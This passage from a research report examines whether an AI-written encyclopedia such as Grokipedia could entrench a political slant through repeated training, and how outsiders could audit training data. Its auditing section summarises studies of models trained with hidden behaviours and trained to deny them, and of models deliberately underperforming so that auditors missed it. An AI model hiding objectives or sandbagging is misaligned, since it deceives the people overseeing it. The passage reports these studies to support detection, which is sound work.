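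In their mathematical version, one chatbot and $N-1$ users estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps taking new measurements, with random errors, and combines them with the chatbot's announced estimate. The chatbot gives each user's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the chatbot's a weight of $\lambda_2$, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group is certain to reach the truth if

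$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 \le 1$$

and certain to miss it otherwise. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in.

Above the threshold, the group's confidence grows exponentially while the real evidence grows only in proportion to time. Each new measurement therefore counts for less than the one before. In the toy model's terms, $r$ shrinks towards zero even though everyone is still taking measurements.

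Even a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may not cross this threshold because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows. If the chatbot simply averaged its users' beliefs, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$, and lock-in would require users to trust the chatbot more than themselves. The theorem shows how lock-in could happen, but it can't be used to estimate how close lock-in is.

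Their simulation replaced the numbers with written opinions. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with views taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that summarised everyone's views and announced the result. After 200 rounds, the group had converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. But the agents were told how far to trust the authority and never received outside evidence, which amounts to setting $r$ to zero. It isn't surprising that they converged under these conditions, but it is surprising that they converged on such extreme positions.

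The third part of the study used real conversations from a site that gave 167,062 people access to ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues arranged 5.4 million concepts from these conversations into a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They then measured how widely users' messages ranged across the tree, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics and religion. Over the year, the range narrowed for GPT-4 and widened for GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users found changes in the same direction on six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

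Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The measure also doesn't test the hypothesis directly, because people can ask about a narrower range of subjects without agreeing more about any of them.

### Whether repeated training strengthens a slant

Research on *model collapse* covers the part of the loop in which models learn from earlier models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output gradually lose information about the original human text (recounted in Kovač, Perez and colleagues, *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, 2025). Rare material disappears first.

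In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers in most such experiments discarded the old data at every round, whereas real developers keep adding to theirs. They pretrained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. Later models got worse when each model's output replaced the previous data, but did as well as the first or better when the output was added to the original stories.

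They also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model. Round $i$ adds error proportional to $1/i^2$, so the total error never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first round.

That guarantee covers random errors, which partly cancel out. It would not cover a slant that always points the same way. Suppose every model adds an equal-sized batch of text with extra slant $s$ to the pile, and nobody adds new human text. The slant of the $n$th model is then

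$$s\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n}\right)$$

which is about $1.9s$ for the tenth model and $4.2s$ for the hundredth, and has no upper limit. Keeping old human text slows an owner's slant a great deal, but only a steady supply of new human text would stop it.

Later work on collapse also puts more emphasis on new text. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one argument that accumulating data only delays collapse, and another that collapse can occur even when developers mix real and synthetic data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points to evidence that regularly adding new real data prevents it, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also treats fresh data as critical. Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions, some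 of which conflict, and argues that the popular version exaggerates the threat.

Collapse and lock-in are different failures. A developer would notice a model that wrote nonsense, but a slanted encyclopedia can be fluent and varied. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) gives an example of bias growing while general ability seems intact. It measured the gap between men and women in how well models identified their occupations from short biographies. The gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 points over repeated training on human text but reached between 14 and 20 with synthetic text. The increase generally came before scores on a standard knowledge test fell significantly.

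Political slant changes less predictably. Kovač and colleagues trained chains of small models on tweets by US senators, adding new human tweets in each of 20 generations. The models' tweets became more neutral over time, apparently because neutral tweets replaced extreme ones from both sides. When the tweets started moderately left-wing, the final slant was further left, and when they started moderately right-wing, it ended up left-wing. The models were probably moving towards their default slant. An owner who wanted a different slant would have to counteract that default at every rewrite.

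In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows by itself. They gave models one of several traits, such as cynicism about human nature or pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. In the experiments with documents, the closest to an encyclopedia, the trait usually persisted or faded, and it grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. The clearest cases of growth came from very small datasets, and those models also became less coherent. Roe and colleagues mention an earlier study in which political bias grew over rounds of training, but it used GPT-2, a much older model.

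The exception was a form of post-training that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. When Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers, its traits grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme. This mostly stopped when they restarted from the original model each round.

For encyclopedias, these results suggest that $s$ is close to zero unless somebody keeps adding slant on purpose. Slant that is already there may still persist, since in chat experiments with enough data, a trait lasted at least 20 rounds without anyone reinforcing it.

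### How far people follow a model

The toy model is very sensitive to $k$, the extent to which independent writers follow the language model. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the encyclopedia case. In it, 1,912 Americans read accounts of two historical events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. The accounts came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. All were factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

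Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47, compared with 3.57 for readers of the default version, 3.67 for the liberal one and 3.36 for the conservative one. The framing therefore changed opinions slightly without any false statements. The default result is a reason to worry about more than Musk, because OpenAI's model moved readers to the left of Wikipedia without being instructed to.

These figures allow a very rough estimate of how far readers moved from the Wikipedia average towards the position of the text they read. If the two texts stood at opposite ends of the scale, readers of the liberal text moved about 13% of the way and readers of the conservative text about 4%. The texts were presumably less extreme than that, so the true percentages would be higher.

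Talking to a biased chatbot can also affect people's political decisions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans divided a city budget after talking to a chatbot with a hidden liberal, conservative or neutral slant. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut the share for public safety by an average of 6.6 percentage points and raised the share for education by 5.0. Democrats who talked to the conservative one cut education by 5.7 points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. The conversations averaged about five messages. Only 54% of people with a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, and there was no sign that noticing it reduced its effect, though the study was too small to be sure.

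Writing assistants may matter more for the loop, because they put the model's words directly into people's text. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about public issues with autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The writers' attitudes moved towards the side the suggestions favoured. Explaining the bias to them before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

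A more pointed warning seems to help. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of views most economists reject. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had first told people it was biased against their party. Perhaps people discount a political opponent more readily than a biased machine. If so, Grokipedia has less influence on people who dislike its well-known owner. Similarly, Shu and colleagues' conservative text had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives. A feedback loop that mainly influenced sympathetic readers would push groups of readers apart instead of locking everyone into one view.

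These shifts are not estimates of $k$, which also depends on how long the effect lasts, how many writers use the model and how much of their changed opinion gets into what they publish. Most of the experiments measured opinions straight after exposure, but *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites a large experiment in which some of the effects were still present weeks later. Suppose readers move 10% of the way towards a text, 30% of writers read it, and half of the effect lasts and reaches their writing. Then $k$ is 0.015, and the drift at $w = 0.5$ falls from 0.083 to about 0.015 per round. Repeated use would raise $k$. Karell, the senior author of the history study, calls its effects modest but says in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts.

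### Wikipedia's readers and editors

The loop also gets stronger if independent text becomes scarcer, and Wikipedia is the most important source to watch. Its human page views were 8% lower from March to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, attributes the drop to AI summaries, chatbots and social media. The count is uncertain because some bots imitate people. An apparent surge of readers from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be bots.

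Google's AI summaries account for some of the loss. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that the summaries reduced visits to Wikipedia from search by about 5%. Google disputes the measure.

The foundation is concerned because its readers are also its future editors and donors. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes its warning that with fewer visits, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content". This is a prediction, and the figures above count visits, not editors. Only a small minority of readers ever edit, and those who only want to look up a date may be the least likely to start. Even if the amount of independent text shrank by the same 8%, the toy model's added slant would rise by only about 9%.

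The volunteers also have to check large amounts of machine-written text that may contain errors, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian. Any of this text that gets past them raises $k$ without changing anyone's mind. Claessens's *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* (2026) reports that, at its annual conference in July 2026, the foundation set out a strategy to keep Wikipedia from disappearing behind chatbots.

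### Reasons to doubt lock-in

The toy model has one owner and one line of models, whereas real developers compete and choose their own training text. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, found that variety itself had some benefit. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, pooled what the models wrote, and retrained them on the pool for ten rounds. A single model did best over the first few rounds, but four models did best over all ten. They measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text, so the result concerns general accuracy rather than politics.

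Competing models offer less protection against lock-in if they learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats models as points in a network and proves, for a wide range of cases, that a model collapses only if some chain of training data connects it to an unstable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic text can avoid collapse if that text comes from a stable model. By analogy, a competing model that never trains on Grokipedia could still pick up its slant from web pages that copied it. *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future* (Gildersleve, 2025) argues that competing platforms have little reason to promote Grokipedia, but their chatbots have cited it.

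Grokipedia has also struggled to keep its readers. Its visits from the United States fell from more than 460,000 on 28 October 2025, the day after it opened, to about 35,000 a day two weeks later. The estimate of 6.7 million visits worldwide in June 2026 suggests that it still has an audience, though small by Wikipedia's standards. Low traffic limits how many people take in its claims directly, which keeps $k$ down. It doesn't affect $w$, because a company can train a model on an encyclopedia whether or not people read it.

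New events are a more general obstacle to lock-in. A model can rewrite existing information, but an election result or a court ruling has to be reported by somebody who was there. Gildersleve found that Wikipedia's editors had updated their article on Donald Trump 185 times in the three weeks after Grokipedia's launch, while Grok had approved one change to Grokipedia's article. An owner can frame the news but still needs reporters, whose accounts add facts that the loop did not produce. New reporting protects articles on current affairs much better than those on history or biography, where there may be no new evidence to correct an old article.

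Finally, a company can reverse its choice of training text. It sets $w$ each time it trains a model, and it can go back to an earlier copy of the data, much as Roe and colleagues stopped traits from growing by returning to the original model. It cannot reset readers' opinions in this way. An old copy of Wikipedia would also contain nothing about the years since it was saved, and if the volunteers had left in the meantime, there might be no independent account of those years to add.

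## How outsiders can test for a curated corpus

Companies rarely publish what text they chose to train a model on, so outsiders have to look for evidence of curation. What they can find depends on their access. Anyone can question a chatbot, some services also report the probability that the model gave each token, and a few developers release their models' weights and training data.

### Questions and answers

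An auditor who can only ask a model questions can check its answers for errors that appear in only one encyclopedia. If the model repeats such errors with web search turned off, it has probably learned from that encyclopedia or from text based on it.

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, tested a deliberate version of this idea. They invented a dessert called Heritage Pie, supposedly from Argentina and made with pheasant, okra and papaya. They then further trained an existing 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of ordinary text, plus 1,000 documents about the pie. After another round of training on trivia questions, the model gave the planted details 76.5% of the time. That was 15.8 standard deviations above the average score for randomly chosen details.

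The planted documents made up roughly half a percent of that text, and the model saw them near the end of its training. When the team trained small models from scratch on 100 million tokens, the effect was reliable at every document length only with 256 or more documents, and it weakened as they added ordinary text. A mistake in one Grokipedia article might appear a handful of times among trillions of tokens, so this kind of test could easily miss it. The test would be more likely to detect a developer that generated more than a thousand training samples from each article, as the makers of SYNTH did with Wikipedia.

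An auditor who wants to find out whether a new version of Grok was trained on Grokipedia could collect 600 small errors from a saved copy of the site, such as the wrong birthplace for a county commissioner, and check that no other website contains them. This excludes errors that Grok copied from Wikipedia and errors that have been publicized. Bill Adair, for example, has written about the mistakes in his entry, so a model could have learned them from his article.

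Each question offers five answers: the correct one, Grokipedia's error, and three other wrong answers that sound about as plausible. A model that picks at random among the wrong answers will choose Grokipedia's error in 25% of the questions it gets wrong. The results in this table are invented.

| Model | Wrong answers | Matched Grokipedia's error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Grok | 240 | 108 | 45% |
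| Grok version from before Grokipedia's launch | 260 | 78 | 30% |
| Another company's new model | 250 | 75 | 30% |

The older Grok can't have learned these errors from the published site, yet it picks them more often than chance, probably because Grok wrote them and they are plausible. The fair baseline for the new Grok is therefore the older one's rate of 30%. The difference of 15 percentage points is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck.

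The auditor also has to make sure Grok isn't reading Grokipedia while it answers. The auditor turns search off and supplies a neutral system prompt through the company's API, though the company could still add hidden instructions. Another 200 questions cover errors that Grokipedia introduced after the new model's release, so the model can't have trained on them. If the model picks those errors 45% of the time as well, it is either looking pages up or making the same mistakes independently. If it picks them only 30% of the time, training is the best explanation for the difference.

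Other results would have counted against the idea that the company deliberately trained on Grokipedia. If the older Grok had also scored 45%, the errors would be typical of Grok models in general. If other companies' new models had scored 45%, the errors would probably have spread through ordinary web crawls.

Even the pattern in the table leaves some doubt about how the errors reached the model. The company might have trained on the unpublished material behind the site, on old chatbot answers with the same errors, or on a web crawl that happened to include Grokipedia. A score of 30% would not rule out training on Grokipedia, because a model may not retain an obscure fact that appeared only once in its training data.

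Differences in framing are harder to use, since many sources may share a framing. An auditor could have a model write several hundred politicians' biographies and measure how steeply the biographies' political lean rises as the politicians get more conservative, as Koch and Posztos did for the two encyclopedias. But if Grok's biographies had a slope like Grokipedia's, this would be weak evidence that Grok was trained on Grokipedia, because Grok may write that way anyway. The same slope in another company's model would be stronger evidence.

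*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a match can be without a comparison. The paper looked for close matches between a model's answers and those in a public question-and-answer dataset. After fine-tuning on the dataset, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 matched 1,490 of 9,157 answers in four categories, but it had already matched 620 before fine-tuning. One question said that Alice's parents had three daughters, named two of them and asked for the third, which any competent model would get right.

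They solve this by building two groups of reference models, one trained on the dataset and one not, and checking which group the suspect model resembles more. This method was correct in nearly all their tests, but it became unreliable when a developer had trained on less than half of the dataset. The Wikipedia and Grokipedia models that Elbouanani and colleagues trained could be a starting point for such reference groups. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another method that needs only text output. The tester fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the dataset and measures how much its output on the rest changes, so this method works only if the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

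### Token probabilities

*Membership inference* is testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods work because a model usually predicts its training text better than new text. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced an early method that uses only the least probable tokens in a passage, because text the model has trained on tends to contain fewer very improbable tokens.

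Researchers testing these methods usually have to guess which texts a model trained on. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) could count the copies of each sentence, because the developers of the OLMo 2 and Pythia models published their training data. On sentences from the middle of well-known novels, a test based on prediction error scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sentences with hundreds of copies were no easier to identify than those with fewer than ten. The score rose to 0.83 for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. But such lines are common in every large corpus, so recognising them does not reveal which corpus a model trained on.

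Nik Khah also replaced one word in each of 92 sentences with a near-synonym. The models predicted the original more easily in more than 90% of cases, and by about the same margin whether it had appeared once or a hundred times in training. The difference therefore came from the author's choice of words rather than from memorization. A direct comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia would have a similar problem. Machine-written prose tends to be easy for models to predict, so a model could have lower perplexity on Grokipedia without having trained on any of it.

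Shared wording causes even more trouble. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned 128 copies of a small model on different selections of news reports. They set their test to wrongly flag 1% of unseen reports as training data when the training data contained nothing similar. When it contained a near-copy, such as another outlet's version of the same story, the test wrongly flagged 99.7%. For Wikipedia passages, the false-positive rate rose from 1.4% to 81%.

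If a share $p$ of an encyclopedia's articles have near-copies in the training data, and the test wrongly flags a fraction $a$ of articles without near-copies and $b$ of those with them, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} = (1-p)\,a + p\,b$$

Suppose the 56% of Grokipedia's launch entries that acknowledged Wikipedia all gave the same test results as the news reports. The test would then flag about 56% of Grokipedia in a model trained on Wikipedia but not on Grokipedia. The real figure would probably differ, because fine-tuning a small model leaves stronger traces than ordinary pretraining does.

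An auditor can reduce this problem by testing only passages that Grok rewrote thoroughly. In the same study, a test set for a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of 10% on paraphrases with different wording. An auditor can also calibrate the test on models that have trained on the near-copies but not on the passage in question. Liu and colleagues found that this method identified the exact Wikipedia passage almost perfectly, but they trained 96 small models to do it, and nobody outside a large company could afford to do the same with models the size of Grok.

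Comparing dated versions of the same articles may be a better test for encyclopedias. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured models' perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. For models trained on the Pile, perplexity was lowest around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. An auditor could run the same test on copies of Grokipedia from before and after the apparent rewrite in March 2026. Grok wrote both versions, so differences between human and machine prose would matter less, although a newer Grok may write differently.

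The method can detect text that a model trained on, but not which website the text came from. One model that Cheng and colleagues tested had trained on a web corpus that excluded wikipedia.org. It still matched Wikipedia's text from around January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it excluded Grokipedia's website even if it trained on copies of Grokipedia's articles.

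*Dataset inference* combines weak signals from thousands of passages. The auditor compares passages from the suspected corpus with similar ones that were certainly not in the model's training data, and tests whether the model predicts the first group better by more than chance would explain. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such methods on 25 models, and the methods were correct in 201 of 335 tests. With 2,000 documents from each of several parts of the Pile, the original method was correct in 28 of 32 tests. It produced false positives when the two groups of text differed in other ways. A rival method classified everything as training data, so it was correct only half the time.

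Grokipedia has more than enough text for such a test, but unseen text to compare it with is hard to find. Articles that Grok wrote after the model's release are certainly unseen, but they cover newer subjects and may come from a different version of Grok. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes having a model write the comparison text. On the Wikipedia part of the Pile, this method correctly separated articles in the training data (p = 0.04) from articles outside it (p = 1.00). Zarzecki and colleagues found that the method failed with only 2,000 documents, because the model writing the comparison text was too weak.

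All these tests need token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Outsiders can still try to get a chatbot to recite a passage, but *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) argues that even an exact completion doesn't prove the passage was in the training data under the usual definitions, which are based on overlapping strings of text.

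### Weights and training data

With the weights and the training data, researchers can ask which documents affected an answer. *Influence functions*, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017, estimate how an output would change if the developer had trained the model without a given document. In simplified form, the influence of document $z$ on question $q$ is

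$$I(z,q) = g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Here $g_z$ and $g_q$ are the gradients for the document and the question, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training error as the weights change. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it. Brazilek and colleagues applied related methods to the animal welfare edits on Wikipedia.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether the documents these approximations pick out contain what the model learned. They removed all sentences with a particular feature, such as a grammatical construction or the two halves of a fact, from the training data and trained a second model on the rest. If only the first model had learned the feature, the removed sentences must have taught it. The documents the approximations ranked highest were relevant on average but often didn't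 contain the feature. The team used small models and at most 5.6 billion tokens.

In one study of larger models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another, keyword search was better than influence estimates at finding documents that stated a fact. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the gap between influential documents and documents that state the fact narrows with scale. Better tests are becoming available. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented facts, so the only possible sources are the documents the researchers wrote.

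Attribution is poorly suited to detecting a slant that thousands of articles share. Each article might have a tiny influence on a model's answer about taxes, even if together they had a large one. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that influence functions can miss such group effects.

Text matching is faster. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens of an open OLMo model for exact matches with the model's answer. It uses a sorted index of the text, so a typical answer takes only about 4.5 seconds. When the model stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool showed training documents with the same words and let the user open the original web page. An auditor could use it to see whether an answer's unusual phrases came from a particular encyclopedia.

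However, a match does not show that the document caused the answer, as the tool's developers warn. The tool also fails to identify the source when the text has been reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks the long matches into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranks first. A developer that had a model rephrase its encyclopedia before training would hide the source in much the same way, even if unintentionally.

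The most convincing test is to retrain the model without the encyclopedia and see what changes. This measures the combined effect of all its articles, but the researchers also have to remove copies on other websites and repeat the training to allow for random variation. Retraining a large model costs far more than any of the other tests. Rerunning only part of the training, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, is cheaper but requires an open model. Outsiders don't have the weights or a list of the training documents for most commercial models, so they can't calculate a gradient or remove a source.

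An inspector with access to the training data could read every document and still miss their combined effect on the model. In October 2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, by Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. A slanted encyclopedia is a milder case, but each of its articles could also pass a fact-check while the overall selection of facts favoured one side.

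### Copies of the encyclopedia

Several of these tests need a reliable copy of the encyclopedia from before the model's training. Triedman and Mantzarlis published a copy of almost every Grokipedia article as it stood at the end of October 2025. No known archive of later versions is as complete. Researchers need copies that the owner can't change, since entries for past decisions in Grokipedia's own log have changed.

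A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one comma in the file produces a different code. If an archive publishes the hash on the day it saves a file, it can later prove that nobody has changed the file since. A company could publish the hash of its private training copy without releasing the text, then show the text to an auditor, who would recalculate the hash to check that it matched. Separate hashes for each article would show which articles had changed, but not how. No hash would prove that the company had used that copy for training.

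A stable change log, like Ruwiki's, is more informative because it records what changed and when. Triedman and Mantzarlis report that when Grokipedia launched, it displayed a log of Grok's changes only on entries that acknowledged Wikipedia as their source. The entries without that acknowledgment generally differed more from Wikipedia.

### Searching for a slant nobody has described

An auditor who doesn't know what a company has changed can't write questions about it in advance. Researchers study this problem by training a hidden trait into a model and asking people or software to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In another 2025 study, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

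Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. These included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions and scepticism towards laws regulating AI. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

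The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had a tool that wrote many opening passages and had the model continue them as plain text. On the models most resistant to auditing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. Tools that examined the model's internal numbers were less useful than the best text-based ones.

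Models that learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. With the plain-text tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of its attempts on document-trained models. In one set of 16 attempts to find the scepticism about AI laws, it succeeded once by chatting and 15 times with the tool. This is somewhat encouraging, because a curated encyclopedia would also teach a model through documents. But each of these models trained on 40,000 documents about a single behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find. Commercial chatbots also rarely let outsiders use them to continue plain text.

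*Distill to Detect* (2026) describes a simple way for auditors without access to a model's weights to look for a preference they can't name in advance. The auditor asks very short questions, such as "Name something you like", on many subjects, each in a new conversation. An item that comes up far more often than expected by chance may be the planted one. This method works better for a bias towards a product or person than for a slant in how a model describes history.

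More recent methods get better results with more access. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven of the AuditBench models it tried. The researchers selected these from 13 models because they displayed their behaviour clearly, so the result doesn't cover subtle cases. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for differences in token probabilities that reveal what a model's fine-tuning was for. In a model with many hidden preferences, it found words such as "chocolate", which the model had learned to add to recipes where it didn't belong.

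*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model's internal features with those of a reference group of models. It detected planted advocacy for an invented dessert brand, for the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, and for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. This advocacy stood out because no other model in the group showed it. A slightly warmer tone towards some politicians would be much harder to distinguish from the ordinary differences between models.

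### What an auditor could establish about Grok

An auditor could run the error test on Grok today with the public copy of Grokipedia, a few hundred carefully checked questions and API access. The comparison with an older Grok is possible as long as the company keeps old versions available, and Timoneda tested Grok 3 alongside Grok 4.3. A clear result would be good evidence that the newer model had learned from Grokipedia's text or something very close to it.

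The auditor could also measure how Grok's political answers had changed between versions but, like Timoneda, could not tell whether the encyclopedia or post-training had caused the change. The auditor also could not tell how much weight Grokipedia had in the training mixture or whether the company had chosen the text or merely crawled it, and could not rule out a private version with different contents. Someone with access to the company's training records could answer most of these questions, but outsiders can see those records only if the company agrees or a law requires it.

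## Disclosure rules and proposed remedies

If developers had to publish a model's sources, outsiders would not have to infer them from its errors. Several governments have rules about training data or political slant, but legislators wrote most of them to address copyright, privacy or safety. For each rule, the table shows whether it would reveal that a developer had replaced Wikipedia with its own text, and whether it would reveal how heavily the developer had weighted that text.

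| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Reveals the replacement? | Reveals the weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, summary of training content | In force, with fines possible since August | Possibly, if the developer lists the websites it crawled | No |
| California's AB 2013 | In force while xAI appeals | Possibly, if courts read it strictly | No |
| US federal procurement guidance | In force until December 2027 unless extended | No, it concerns outputs | No |
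| China's generative AI rules | In force | To the regulator at most | Not to the public |
| State safety laws | In force in California; New York and Illinois follow in January | No | No |

### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, including open ones, to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. These probably include Grok 4, the first model xAI released after Musk announced his plan to rewrite human knowledge.

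The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a standard form for developers to fill in. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to post-training and groups the sources by type.

A developer could stop training on Wikipedia without changing its disclosure form much. Developers often download Wikipedia as a ready-made dataset, and they have to name a public text dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the combined size of all the public text datasets they used. English Wikipedia has about 10 billion tokens, so it would pass that threshold only if the total were less than about 330 billion. Large models usually train on far more public text than that, so Wikipedia can go unnamed even if the developer used it.

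The section on web crawling is more promising because developers must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content. Wikipedia and Grokipedia have millions of pages each, so either site would almost certainly make the list if a developer had crawled it. But SpaceXAI can copy Grokipedia's articles from its own servers instead of crawling the site, and they would then probably belong under synthetic data. In that section, a developer only has to name the model that wrote the text or, if the model isn't on the market, describe it, so SpaceXAI could comply by writing only "Grok".

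A developer that had a model rewrite Wikipedia might avoid even that. The synthetic data section excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data. Rewriting an article goes well beyond the Commission's examples, such as adding text descriptions to images. Still, a developer could argue that removing errors from Wikipedia counts as cleaning it, and Musk described his plan in similar terms.

The Commission chose not to require the exact mix of sources, citing trade secrets. For their total amount of text, developers only tick one of three ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. Open Future, a European policy group that had proposed a more detailed form, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that these broad ranges replaced precise figures for size and composition. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, observes that the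 ranges often group very different models together.

The compulsory part of the form also does not cover retrieval, although the Commission concedes that pages a model reads while answering may significantly influence its output. SpaceXAI could have Grok consult Grokipedia for every question without mentioning it in the summary.

### What developers have disclosed

The largest developers were slow to comply. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any training data summaries in the required form. xAI's first, *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*, is dated 8 July 2026.

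The summary lists no datasets or crawled websites by name. Where the form calls for a list of domains, xAI wrote that the most relevant ones include research repositories, government resources, community sites and "region-specific portals". It confirmed that it trains on synthetic text from its own models, including Grok, a description that could cover anything from coding exercises to an entire encyclopedia. The company crawled the web from January 2024 to June 2026, which includes Grokipedia's first eight months, so the site could also have entered the training data that way.

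SpaceXAI's updated summary (2026), published on 12 August for Grok 4.6, is slightly more detailed. It names Grok 4.3 as one of the models that generate training text and says that other models fill gaps where specialised data is scarce. The only crawled site it names is X. Neither version mentions Wikipedia or Grokipedia, so the public still cannot tell from them whether Grok trained on either.

Other leading developers have done no better. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment by researchers in Dublin, has found 80 summaries and lists 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it. It gives Grok 4.5 a C for both transparency and usefulness, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. In August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer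 had listed the specific websites it crawled. That list is the part of the form most likely to reveal a developer's use of Grokipedia.

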